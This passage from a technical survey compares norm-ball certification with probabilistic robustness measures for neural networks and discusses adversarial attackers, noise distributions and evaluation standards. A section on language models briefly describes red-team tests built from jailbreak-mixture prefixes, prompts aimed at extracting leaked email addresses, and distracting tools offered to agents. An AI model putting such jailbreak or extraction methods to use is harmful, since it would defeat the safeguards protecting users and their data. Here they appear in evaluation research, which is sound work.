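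Most papers use normal or uniform noise. Either takes one line of code to sample and needs only one number, a standard deviation or a range. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, call these choices merely illustrative. Earlier papers on probabilistic robustness treat the distribution as known and require the tester to justify it with evidence from the application, which Wang and colleagues consider often infeasible.

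One difficulty is that real noise can depend on the input. In Wang and colleagues' camera examples, noise may increase in the darker parts of an image, and motion blur may depend on how fast an object is moving. By contrast, temperature drift and constant background vibration affect all of a camera's images in the same way.

A tester who ignores this dependence can miss most of the failures. Suppose the linear classifier receives equal numbers of day and night images, all with a margin of 3. Each input has independent normal noise, with a standard deviation of 2 steps out of 255 by day and 6 by night. The prediction flips on about 1.1% of noisy night images and almost never by day, so the overall rate is about 0.5%. If the tester pools all the noise measurements and applies the resulting standard deviation of about 4.5 steps to every image, the estimated failure rate is 0.1%, a fifth of the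 true average and about a tenth of the night rate.

### The lowest score over a set of distributions

Wang and colleagues propose that a tester who cannot name one distribution should name a set of them and report the lowest probabilistic robustness in the set:

lowest PR(x, ε) = min over distributions D in the set of P( f(x + δ) = y ), with δ drawn from D,

where y is the true label and every D stays inside the ball of radius ε. (Strictly, this is an infimum, because the set may contain no distribution that reaches the lowest value.) The score for a data set is the average over its images.

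They prove that this score lies between two familiar ones:

worst-case score ≤ lowest PR ≤ PR under any one distribution in the set.

The right-hand inequality holds because a minimum cannot exceed any member of the set. The left-hand inequality holds in both possible cases. If no perturbation in the ball produces a wrong label, the image's worst-case score is 1 and the network is right under every distribution, so the lowest PR is also 1. Otherwise the worst-case score is 0, and the lowest PR cannot be below 0 because it is a probability.

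The two scores on the left become equal if the set contains every possible distribution, because one of those distributions always produces the same adversarial example, and the network always gets that example wrong. The measure therefore differs from an ordinary worst-case test only if the tester excludes some distributions, and the result depends on which ones.

The earlier example with 17 brightness shifts, in which the label changes only at +7 and +8, shows how much this matters:

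| Distributions in the set | Lowest probability that the prediction stays the same |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0% |
| Those that give no shift a probability above 10% | 80% |
| Those that are symmetric around zero and never make a larger shift likelier than a smaller one | 88% |
| Only the one with probabilities proportional to 9, 8, …, 1 | 96% |

The network and the boundary are the same in every row. A tester may find it easier to defend a set of distributions than a single one, since "small shifts are at least as common as large ones" is a modest claim about a camera, but that claim still needs evidence.

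### Searching with Gaussian mixtures

Nobody can check every distribution over 3,072 numbers, so Wang and colleagues train a small network to search for a bad one. They use Gaussian mixtures, which combine several bell-shaped clouds of points, each with its own centre, spread and share of the probability. The classifier stays fixed throughout.

1. The small network outputs the centres, spreads and shares of 3, 7 or 12 clouds. These can be the same for all images, or depend on the image, its true label or both.
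2. The program draws perturbations from the mixture. To save computation, each has only 128 or 256 numbers.
3. An up-sampler enlarges each perturbation to the size of the image by interpolation, and a squashing function keeps every value between −ε and +ε.
4. The program adds the perturbations to training images that the classifier labels correctly, and measures how far the correct label's score exceeds the highest other score.
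5. It adjusts the small network to shrink that gap, and repeats the process for 50 passes through the training data.
6. Finally, it draws new perturbations for correctly classified test images and counts how often the label stays correct.

The table shows results for ResNet18, a common image classifier, at ε = 16/255, twice the standard CIFAR-10 radius. Tiny ImageNet is a harder dataset of photographs in 200 classes. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

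| Data set | Uniform noise | Normal noise | Learned distribution | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.21% | 95.28% | 76.29% | 0.00% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 95.17% | 92.26% | 53.20% | 0.00% |

These are percentages of the accuracy on unaltered images, which was 87.72% on CIFAR-10 and 56.99% on Tiny ImageNet. The learned distribution caused errors on about 24% of the perturbed CIFAR-10 images, compared with 3% for uniform noise in the same ball. This example shows how far off a tester's estimate could be if it assumes uniform noise and the real noise is not uniform. The gap is smaller at smaller radii. At 8/255, the network scored 99.30% under uniform noise and 90.98% under a learned distribution.

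### Is the learned score conservative?

Wang and colleagues describe their measure as conservative and say it answers how robust a network is "at least". That is true of the exact minimum over distributions, but a search may miss the worst distribution. The reported score can therefore be higher than the true minimum but not lower, apart from sampling error. They acknowledge part of this in an appendix, showing that restricting the search to mixtures can only raise the score.

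Their own tables show that the search stopped well short of the minimum. They prove that letting the noise depend on the input can only lower the minimum, since a rule that may vary from image to image may also use the same distribution for all of them. These are the scores for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, with seven clouds:

| What the noise may depend on | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.25% |
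| The true label | 64.88% |
| The image | 84.17% |
| Both | 76.27% |

The image-dependent search should have scored 73.25% or lower, but it scored 84.17%, so it missed the minimum by at least 10.9 percentage points. This is an inference from the table, whereas Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger dependence consistently leads to lower scores. The label-dependent result implies a larger shortfall. Each image has only one label, so noise that depends on the label is a special case of noise that depends on the image. The minimum for image-dependent noise is therefore at most 64.88%, and the search missed it by at least 19.3 percentage points. The main results, including the 76.29% for CIFAR-10, come from the search that used both the image and the label.

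Other results in the paper also suggest that the search may not reach the minimum. On a small part of CIFAR-10, a search with three clouds lowered the score from 39% after 100 passes to 25% after 500, and the main experiments used only 50 passes. Wang and colleagues also prove that their training method converges to a point where small adjustments stop helping, but that point need not be the minimum.

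Removing the up-sampler lowered the label-dependent score from 64.88% to 36.92%. This version was left out of the main experiments because it took a lot of computation, was unstable and was hard to apply to larger images. Part of the difference may come from a change in the set of distributions. The up-sampler saves computation, but its interpolation also limits the test to smooth perturbations, in which neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts. Without it, each pixel can change separately. Excluding such noise might be reasonable for a smeared lens, but not for a sensor whose pixels vary independently.

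The quality of the search can also distort comparisons between networks. ResNet50, a larger classifier, scored 86.84% on CIFAR-10, about 10 points above ResNet18, although ResNet18 did better under uniform noise. The search had used each network's own image features. When it used ResNet18's features for both, ResNet18 scored 76.27% and ResNet50 scored 80.12%. With ResNet50's features, they scored 86.41% and 86.81%. Most of the 10-point difference therefore came from how well the search worked.

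Changes outside a ball can also do more damage than a low score over the ball suggests. Wang and colleagues tested networks on motion blur at the mildest of the standard strengths. Seven of the 12 ordinarily trained networks, and all nine trained to withstand attacks, did worse under blur than under the learned distribution. ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet kept 33.78% of its accuracy under blur, compared with 53.20% under the learned distribution. This does not contradict the theorem, because blur can move an image outside the ball. The learned score was still closer to the blur result than the 95.17% for uniform noise, so it is a better warning of fragility.

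### Starting from measurements

A tester who can measure the noise may not need a formula for its distribution. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (Anderson, 2020) gives a method for calculating an upper limit on the probability of misclassification under noise of any distribution. The method uses only samples of the noisy inputs and the network's outputs, and the limit holds with very high probability if there are enough samples. In principle, the samples could come from the recorded errors of a real sensor. In tests with uniform noise on MNIST classifiers, the method certified a radius nearly 50 times as large as the best earlier method could.

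Recorded errors preserve the links between inputs, which a formula can easily get wrong. But they describe only the conditions of the recording. If an engineer records a camera's errors only on dry days, more samples will reduce the statistical uncertainty about dry days but give no information about rain.

With fewer measurements, a tester may be able to estimate only the noise's average and covariance (how much each input varies and how strongly each pair varies together). In *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, Kishida (2025) considers every distribution with a given average and covariance, partly because these can often be estimated from data.

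The linear classifier shows how much this leaves open. Under uniform noise at 8/255, its margin averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1.004. Another distribution could have the same average and standard deviation but put the margin at 0 in about 10% of cases and at 3.34 in the rest. The prediction would then fail 10% of the time instead of 0.14%. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, shows that no distribution with those two values can do worse:

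failure rate ≤ s² / (s² + m²) = 1.008 / (1.008 + 9) ≈ 10%,

where m is the average margin and s its standard deviation.

Kishida limits how severe failures are as well as how often they occur. The measure of severity is conditional value at risk, the average over the worst cases, which Robey and colleagues used in training. For the linear classifier, the margin averages at least 3 − 2 × 1.004 = 0.99 over the worst fifth of cases, whatever the distribution. For a real network, the method encloses each ReLU between quadratic limits and checks the result with convex optimisation.

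In one experiment, Kishida drew inputs from six distributions with the same average and covariance as small images of the digit 6. A network with 98% test accuracy was right on every input from the uniform and normal distributions but on only 94.3% from Student's t, which produces extreme values more often. In the worst fifth of the Student's t cases, the score for 6 was on average slightly below the highest score for any other digit. Knowing the average and covariance was therefore not enough to predict the failure rate. The experiment does not measure local robustness, because the distributions described variation across images of a 6, including odd handwriting, rather than noise around one image.

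*Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) restricts the set of possible noise distributions to those that stay within ±ε and have tails no heavier than a normal curve's. Its verifier computes an upper bound on a network's confidence on inputs unlike its training data. Adding the tail condition gave stronger guarantees than using the range alone.

None of these restrictions separates what a tester knows about each input from what the tester knows about the links between them. Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, allow uncertainty about both. The tester supplies:

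- for each input, a lower and an upper curve for the probability that its value is below any given number;
- for all the inputs together, limits on how they depend on each other.

The method carries these limits through the network layer by layer. It produces lower and upper bounds on the probability that the output satisfies a safety requirement, and these bounds hold for every distribution that fits the tester's information. The lower bound is guaranteed, unlike the lowest probability found by searching for bad distributions.

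The limits on dependence are essential. Suppose a tester knows that each of the linear classifier's inputs has uniform noise between −8/255 and +8/255, but not how the noise in different inputs varies together. The failure rate could then be anywhere from 0 to about 97%. It is 0 if the changes always cancel. It is about 97% if the changes to all the inputs raise the margin strongly in about 3% of cases and together lower it by just over 3 in the rest.

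The computation the method requires grows exponentially with the number of units per layer, and Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues leave a working implementation to future work. For now, the method is far from practical for image classifiers.

### Distributions of prompts for language models

Certification of language models now also uses stated distributions. The tester writes a program that produces random prompts, draws a sample, judges each response and calculates a confidence interval for the share that are acceptable. The usual choice, the Clopper–Pearson interval, is valid for any sample size if the draws are independent and come from the same distribution. These tests check whether responses are acceptable rather than whether they stay constant, but the tester still has to decide which inputs to include and how much weight to give them.

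*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines its own distributions. It adds random prefixes to fixed sets of prompts designed to reveal bias. The prefixes are of three kinds: random strings of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), mixtures of known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), and small changes to jailbreaks in the model's embedding space. The paper says these distributions take little computation to produce. That makes the test practical, but it does not show how often users would send such prompts.

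*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing prompt distributions and leaves the choice of distribution to whoever writes the test. The programmer builds a graph of concepts or questions, assigns weights to its parts, and turns random pieces of it into prompts. One graph, taken from earlier work on harmful conversations, links questions with similar meanings. A random path through it gives a conversation that moves between related topics, and the reason for using this distribution is that the conversations stay coherent.

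Lumos was also used to test models that advise a self-driving car from images. For right turns in the rain, the model Qwen-VL gave safe responses at most 10% of the time, a bound that holds with high confidence. That is alarming under almost any weighting of the scenes. A result of 99% would depend much more on the weights, because the unsafe 1% might be scenes that are rare in the program but common on the road. The confidence interval doesn't account for this mismatch, and drawing more prompts doesn't reduce it.

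A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt, because it picks each token at random according to a set of probabilities. This adds a second distribution, which the model and its settings determine. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) studies only this randomness, calculating bounds on the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Well-trained models produce harmful answers so rarely that ordinary sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero. The method therefore steers generation towards harmful answers to find a valid lower bound above zero. The tester doesn't have to guess a distribution, but the result covers only that prompt.

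*BEAVER* (2025) combines the two kinds of randomness. For each prompt, it calculates guaranteed limits on the probability of a bad output. It then uses a random sample of prompts to make a statistical claim about the whole distribution. The practitioner chooses that distribution, which should cover the attacks and contexts in which someone could pose a request. One test used 300 adversarial prompts that tried to extract email addresses from a leaked collection. A prompt counted as risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of outputting an address. At 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution were risky for each of five models.

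The 10% is a probability over the model's possible answers to one prompt, while the 42% is a share of the prompts. If the practitioner added harmless prompts until they made up half of the distribution, the guaranteed share would fall to about 21%, even though no model had changed.

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) tests agents that choose among software tools, some of which may distract them from the right one. A second language model helps to produce the distribution. In each round, it generates new tools based on the agent's previous choice, and a fixed program restricts them to forms that a real publisher could deploy. Tools are therefore included because someone could publish them, which is a weaker reason than evidence that someone will. For four agents and five kinds of distraction, the highest plausible success rate with the added tools was below the lowest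 plausible rate without them.

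## When does a hard boundary serve better, and when a distribution?

If a prediction is certified to stay constant over a norm ball, its failure rate is zero under any perturbation distribution that stays inside the ball. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) states more generally that worst-case robustness is a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. A low failure rate, however, does not rule out adversarial examples.

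A certificate also limits the failure rate under noise that sometimes leaves the ball:

failure rate ≤ probability that the perturbation falls outside the certified ball.

The region for the aircraft fuel network, three standard deviations wide, covered 96.81% of the noise, so a requirement proved on that region can fail on at most 3.19% of noisy readings. For a CIFAR-10 image, a region of the same width contains only about one noisy image in 4,000. A proof on that region limits the failure rate only to a bound above 99.9%, which is useless even if the network is robust.

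### Guarantee, opponent, cost and assumption

If a prediction stays constant everywhere inside a hard boundary, an attacker who stays inside it can't change the prediction, even with full knowledge of the network. Testing with a distribution doesn't rule out such an attack, since random noise in the linear example rarely caused a failure even at 32 times the radius an attacker needed.

The drawback of a hard boundary is that it is all-or-nothing. A certificate at ε = 8/255 covers an image in which all 3,072 pixel values change by 8/255, but not one in which a single value changes by 9/255. One adversarial example inside the ball violates the property, even if no sensor will ever produce it. The failure rate under a distribution hardly changes when one rare image is added or removed, so it suits noise much better.

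A verifier's running time depends mostly on the network and the region, and the verifier may never finish. Sampling works on a network of any size, but ruling out a smaller failure rate takes more runs, and no number of runs can show that the rate is zero.

Hard boundaries and distributions each depend on an assumption about the world that neither a proof nor a sample can check. A hard boundary requires the true label to stay the same everywhere inside it, and this assumption failed for the certified MNIST network. Rare points where the label changes barely affect a failure rate measured under noise. A distribution requires perturbations to occur in use about as often as the tester assumed. Reporting the lowest score over a set of distributions, as Wang and colleagues propose, weakens that assumption but doesn't remove it.

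### Do real attackers stay inside a ball?

Protection against an attacker inside the ball is valuable only if attackers have a reason to stay there. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that they seldom do. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random example from the data and may change it by at most ε under some norm. They then looked for real systems whose attackers face such limits, and found attackers with quite different ones:

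- Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but can crop the video or add a wide border. The viewers want the stream to survive, so the changes can be obvious.
- A group of people banned from a building needs to get any one member past a face-recognition camera and the guards. Any disguise will do if it looks like a real, uncovered face.
- A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can compose it from scratch, so there is no original message to stay close to.
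- A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything at all.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reports no convincing case in which an attacker needed a change that nobody could notice. The most common example in the literature is a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars, but the attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Wind also knocks signs down, so the car has to cope with missing signs even without an attacker.

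Some attackers don't need to perturb the input, because they can submit ordinary examples and wait for the model to make a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Many defences lower accuracy on ordinary examples, which makes this attack easier.

They also tested an MNIST network that had withstood every published attack within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3. Their attack left the digit and the pixels near it alone but could change the background by any amount. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random straight line across the image also fooled the network, after a median of six tries and without access to its weights.

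These results show that passing a test over a ball is not sufficient for security. Defenders of the ball can reply that it is a controlled test of a necessary condition. If every image in a small ball keeps its true label, an attacker who can make any content-preserving change can also make the changes in the ball, so a network that fails inside the ball fails against that attacker too. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant norm-ball attacks as a toy problem of roughly this kind, one that would be easy to evaluate and might have a solution that carried over to harder problems. By 2018 the best methods were essentially optimising the test score directly, and their robustness did not seem to carry over.

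The reply is logically sound if the ball is small enough. It justifies rejecting a network that fails, but not trusting one that passes. It also doesn't settle whether a defence is worth the loss of ordinary accuracy, and the paper's authors disagree about this. Most of them hold that a classifier that makes more mistakes should only be easier to attack. One of them, Goodfellow, replies that the number of mistakes usually doesn't matter in security, but whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them does.

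Goodfellow gives the example of an attack that computes one perturbation per image in a single step. Most undefended networks fail on these perturbations with very high probability, but a tester who samples the ball at random will never draw one because they take up none of its volume. A low failure rate on random samples is therefore poor evidence that a network can withstand a capable attacker.

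A distribution can still describe attackers whose method doesn't depend on the defender's network. Their inputs follow a fixed distribution, so the defender can collect examples and test on them. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter designed to recognise deliberately misspelled words, because spammers were using that trick at the time, although the filter still made mistakes in the worst case. Once attackers adapt to the network, no fixed distribution exists, and the measured failure rate no longer applies.

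### Tolerating a few failures is like shrinking the region

Many definitions of probabilistic robustness let an input pass if at most a fraction ρ of its perturbations cause a failure. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) relates this tolerance to the size of a hard-boundary region. Zhang and Sun also require that the network label the input itself correctly and that ρ be below one half.

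Their result for perturbations spread evenly over an ℓ∞ ball concerns the best possible classifier. For that classifier, they state, the prediction around every passing input is constant on a smaller ball of radius

r = ε · (1 − (2ρ)^(1/n)),

where n is the number of values in the input. It follows that the share of inputs that can pass with tolerance ρ at radius ε is never higher than the share that can have correct, constant predictions at radius r.

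The formula comes from how far two balls can overlap:

1. Take two inputs that pass with different labels, A and B, and consider the overlap of their balls.
2. The network gives each point in the overlap only one label, so each point is a failure for at least one of the two inputs.
3. Each input tolerates failures on a fraction ρ of its ball. The overlap can therefore fill at most a fraction 2ρ of a ball.
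4. If the two inputs were less than 2r apart, their balls would share more than (1 − r/ε)^n of their volume. With r from the formula, that is more than 2ρ, which step 3 rules out.
5. The inputs are therefore at least 2r apart, and balls of radius r around them do not overlap. Some classifier can be constant on every such ball and keep all the labels that passed.

Steps 1 to 4 apply to any network, but they only ensure that inputs that pass the test and belong to different classes are kept apart. An ordinary network can pass the test at an input and still have an adversarial example less than r away from that input.

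In the earlier task with two classes on a line, class A is spread from 0 to 10 and class B from 8 to 18, and requiring constant predictions within ε = 1 limits accuracy to 80%. With a tolerance of 10%, r is 0.8. If the classifier switches from A to B at 9, the ball around 8.2 runs from 7.2 to 9.2, and exactly a tenth of it lies beyond the switch, so 8.2 just passes. The limit on accuracy rises to 82%, the same as for constant predictions within 0.8. A tolerance of 25% raises it to 85%, and as the tolerance approaches one half, the limit approaches 90%, the best possible ordinary accuracy on this task.

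On a line, a small tolerance makes a small difference. With more numbers in the input, it removes nearly the whole ball. The table shows r as a share of ε:

| Numbers in the input | ρ = 1% | ρ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 80% |
| 2 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 32% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| 3,072 | 0.13% | 0.05% |

For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, a tolerance of 1% reduces the guaranteed radius from 8 brightness steps to about a hundredth of a step. Stored images change in whole steps, so the smaller ball contains only the original image. The tolerance recovers almost all of the accuracy lost by requiring constant predictions, but it also removes almost all of the guaranteed protection against an attacker. To keep even half of the original radius, the tester would have to lower the tolerance ρ to about 10⁻⁹²⁵, which no sampling method could measure.

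This collapse happens because each of the 3,072 numbers varies independently. If the only perturbation is a uniform brightness shift, one number describes it, and a 1% tolerance trims the permitted range by only 2%. The same tolerance can therefore have a small effect for brightness shifts but a very large effect for pixel noise.

Zhang and Sun also prove that the limit on passing inputs rises with ρ and lies between the limit for constant predictions and the limit for ordinary accuracy. With ρ = 10% on image data, their estimate was close to the limit for ordinary accuracy and over 27% higher than the limit for constant predictions. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the best existing training method came within 0.2% of the estimated limit. Calculating this limit, like their earlier one for certified accuracy, requires the probability of each label at each image, which nobody knows exactly.

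The optimal classifier in their analysis gives each input the most common label among its neighbours. A tester can imitate this with any network by running it on perturbed copies of the input and taking the most common prediction. With 100 copies per image, this voting raised the share of CIFAR-10 images that passed from 76.07% to 81.38% for a network trained on randomly altered images. It added only 0.14 points for a network that already scored 90.63%, and every prediction takes about 100 times as much computation.

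### Does training for one kind of robustness give the other?

A developer may get both kinds of robustness from one training run, even though they differ in theory. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 training methods on seven data sets, using 229 networks. Some methods train on adversarial examples, and others on random perturbations. The table shows results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and its last two columns give the probability that a correctly classified image stays correct under uniform noise.

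| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Uniform random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Conditional value at risk | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 68.27% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that improves a perturbation in many small steps. Training against it made the network far more robust to attacks and to noise, including noise four times as large as the smallest tested. Training on random perturbations helped against noise but left the network with no resistance to AutoAttack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest, as a "bold hypothesis", that separate training methods for probabilistic robustness may have little practical use.

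Their scores make that hypothesis look stronger than it is, because they leave out images that the network gets wrong before any noise is added. Multiplying each score by the network's accuracy without noise gives roughly the share of all noisy images that it labels correctly, ignoring the few that noise turns from wrong to right. At a noise level of 0.03, the ordinary network gets 92.6% right and the adversarially trained one 83.5%. At 0.12, the ordinary network gets 44.6% and the adversarially trained one 79.5%. A network trained with normally distributed noise does better than either at moderate levels, with 89.8% at 0.08 compared with 82.1% for the adversarially trained network, though those two are about equal at 0.12. A developer who expects only mild random noise would do better without adversarial training.

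A similar calculation shows how common attacks must be before adversarial training pays off. Suppose a share a of inputs come from an attacker as strong as AutoAttack, the rest are unaltered, and all mistakes are equally costly. The adversarially trained network makes fewer mistakes if

46.34 · a > (94.85 − 83.83) · (1 − a),

which holds when a is above about 19%. For the most accurate adversarial method in the comparison, with 87.55% on unaltered images and 44.77% under attack, the threshold is 14%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an earlier comparison with a threshold of 7.1%. If a successful attack costs much more than an ordinary mistake, the threshold drops accordingly.

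Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, found that training directly for robustness to noise can add to the robustness to noise that adversarial training already gives, but reduces robustness to attacks. Ordinary adversarial training searches for the most damaging perturbation near each image. Their method instead draws a damaging perturbation at random, by repeatedly taking a small step that raises the loss while staying close to the original, and adding noise. It then gives slightly less weight to perturbed images with a high loss, so that the most extreme cases influence training less.

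| Data set and network | Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Under PGD attack | Noise scale 0.1 | Noise scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Adversarial (PGD) | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Probabilistic adversarial | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | Adversarial (PGD) | 49.55% | 24.04% | 92.06% | 58.99% |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | Probabilistic adversarial | 49.95% | 17.26% | 92.28% | 67.12% |

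On CIFAR-10, the new method gained 3.6 points under heavy noise but lost 13.3 under attack. It gained only 0.3 points at the lower noise level, so the trade-off makes sense only where heavy noise is common and attackers are rare. On the wide CIFAR-100 network, another adversarial method, MART, scored 66.51% under heavy noise, close to the new method, and beat it under attack with 24.67%. But MART labelled only 42.61% of unaltered images correctly. No method in the comparison was best on all three measures.

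The cause of the gain is less certain. The paper credits much of it to the weights, but its suggested setting for how strongly they respond to the loss is only 0.001. At that setting, a perturbed image with a loss of 5, meaning the network gives the true label a probability below 1%, gets only about 0.5% less weight than an image with no loss. Removing the weights lowered the CIFAR-10 score under heavy noise from 80.62% to 79.81%, still well above ordinary adversarial training, so most of the improvement there probably comes from the random choice of perturbations.

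### From single inputs to a system in use

A certificate or a failure rate describes one data point, but an engineer is responsible for every input the system will receive. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) points out that local robustness cannot hold at every point, because any network that uses more than one label has inputs arbitrarily close to a change of label. The paper instead requires that two inputs within ε of each other never receive different labels, but allows the network to abstain on one or both.

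Another solution is to accept some failures and weight them by how often they will occur. In software engineering, an operational profile describes the kinds of input a system will receive and how often each will arise. In the earlier example with day and night images, the prediction flipped on about 1.1% of night images and almost never by day. With the same network and noise, a delivery fleet that does a tenth of its driving at night would have a failure rate of about 0.11%, while a taxi that works only at night would have a rate of about 1.1%.

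The risk over a journey also depends on how failures are grouped in time, not only on the failure rate per image. At ten images a second, a failure rate of one in a thousand means 36 wrong labels an hour on average. A system that combines successive images may filter out all of these errors if they are scattered, but if the same glare affects every image for three seconds, the car may miss a pedestrian. The profile therefore has to describe how long perturbations persist as well as how often they occur.

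Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, propose a single score for the whole input distribution. Their score, tower robustness, is the probability that a network gives the true label of an input drawn at random from the data when it classifies a random point from the ball around that input. The name comes from the tower law of probability, under which averaging within each ball and then over all the balls gives the overall average.

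Tower robustness can combine proofs and samples in one average. A certified input counts as 1, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on tower robustness. One of the wide CIFAR-10 networks described earlier had 60.28% certified accuracy at ε = 2/255, so its tower robustness at that radius is at least 60.28%. For inputs that the verifier could not settle, a tester can estimate the share of correct predictions by sampling and include it in the average.

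The score also removes the tolerance ρ, which can make networks look better than they are. Suppose 95% of inputs pass with a tolerance of 10%. If s is the share that passes, then

(1 − ρ) · s ≤ tower robustness ≤ 1 − ρ · (1 − s),

so the network's true score lies anywhere between 85.5% and 99.5%. Mu and Lim use bounds of this form, with an extra allowance for sampling errors, so that testers who chose different tolerances can still compare their networks.

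Among six CIFAR-10 networks tested at ε = 8/255, the one trained with conditional value at risk had the highest guaranteed tower robustness score, over 90.6%, while the one trained against PGD attacks had slightly above 80%. PRBench ranks the two training methods in the opposite order for noise in a ball of about that size, probably mainly because tower robustness counts mistakes on unaltered images. But the network trained with conditional value at risk never withstood AutoAttack in PRBench, so a high tower robustness score is compatible with no protection against a strong attacker.

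Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, combine a hard boundary around each input with a distribution over the inputs. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a large sample of inputs from the distribution the network will face.
2. For each input, record the network's confidence and the distance to the nearest change of label. A verifier or an attack can measure that distance.
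3. Choose a confidence level and find the smallest distance among the sampled inputs with at least that confidence.
4. Conclude that very few new inputs with that much confidence will have a shorter distance.

The method reduces every input to two numbers, confidence and distance, so the required sample does not grow with the size of the network or the number of values in the input. In the strictest setting, Blohm and colleagues used 989,534 images. With 99% probability, fewer than 1% of inputs above the chosen confidence then have a distance shorter than the chosen radius, provided that at least 1% of all inputs are that confident. If one confidence level and distance were fixed in advance, about 46,000 samples without a counterexample would support a similar claim. The larger sample makes the claim valid for every combination at once, so the tester can choose the radius after seeing the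 results.

They checked the guarantees on separate test images in 230 runs with 40 networks, the largest of which had about 9.5 million parameters. The test images were consistent with the guarantees in 211 runs. Many of the other 19 may reflect a mismatch between the sample and the test images. The researchers did not have a million independent photographs, so they produced the samples by adding noise to a smaller set of images.

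Their own theorem shows how much such a mismatch can matter. Let Λ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the sampled distribution and the real one give to any event. In the strictest setting, the limit on the share of confident inputs with a shorter distance becomes

(0.0001 + Λ) / (0.01 − Λ).

The bound is 1% if there is no mismatch between the test data and future inputs. It rises to 12% if the mismatch, Λ, is 0.001, and at 0.005 it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Few engineers could show that their test data match future inputs to within a tenth of a percentage point. An attack used to measure the distance to the nearest change of label can also overestimate that distance, in which case the guarantee covers only changes that the same attack would find.

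This combination suits tests against an attacker who can alter inputs but not choose them, such as someone who tampers with images on their way from a camera. An attacker who can choose the input will look for one of the exceptions, much as in the test set attack.

### How the standards divide the work

International standards also separate proofs from sampling. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly produce the series *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. Part 2 (ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023) covers formal methods, which prove that a property holds. Part 3, still a draft, covers statistical methods, including how to select, apply and manage them. In June 2026, ISO listed it at stage 40.60, which means that ISO's members had finished voting on the draft.

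The division by method doesn't match the division between hard boundaries and distributions. For example, PROVEN uses a formal calculation to bound a probability, and randomised smoothing uses random samples to certify a hard ball. An engineer who follows either part still has to justify the region or distribution from knowledge of the application.

### Matching the description to the situation

| Situation | Description that fits | What the tester must justify |
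|---|---|---|
| An attacker can make only small changes to each number | Norm ball, with a proof | The attacker's limit, and a constant true label throughout the ball |
| An attacker can make any change that preserves the content | Hard-boundary regions for known changes, plus attacks of other kinds | That the list of changes is reasonably complete |
| Sensor errors have known maximums and a failure would be severe | Hyper-rectangle, with a proof | The maximum error of each sensor |
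| Random noise that engineers can record | Distribution taken from the recordings | That conditions in use match the recordings |
| Random noise of uncertain form | Set of distributions, with the lowest score | That the set includes the real noise |
| An operator needs the expected failure rate of a whole fleet | Operational profile with a perturbation distribution | How often each kind of input occurs, and how long perturbations last |
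| An attacker can alter inputs but not choose them | Norm ball around each input in a random sample | The attacker's limit, and that the sample matches future inputs |
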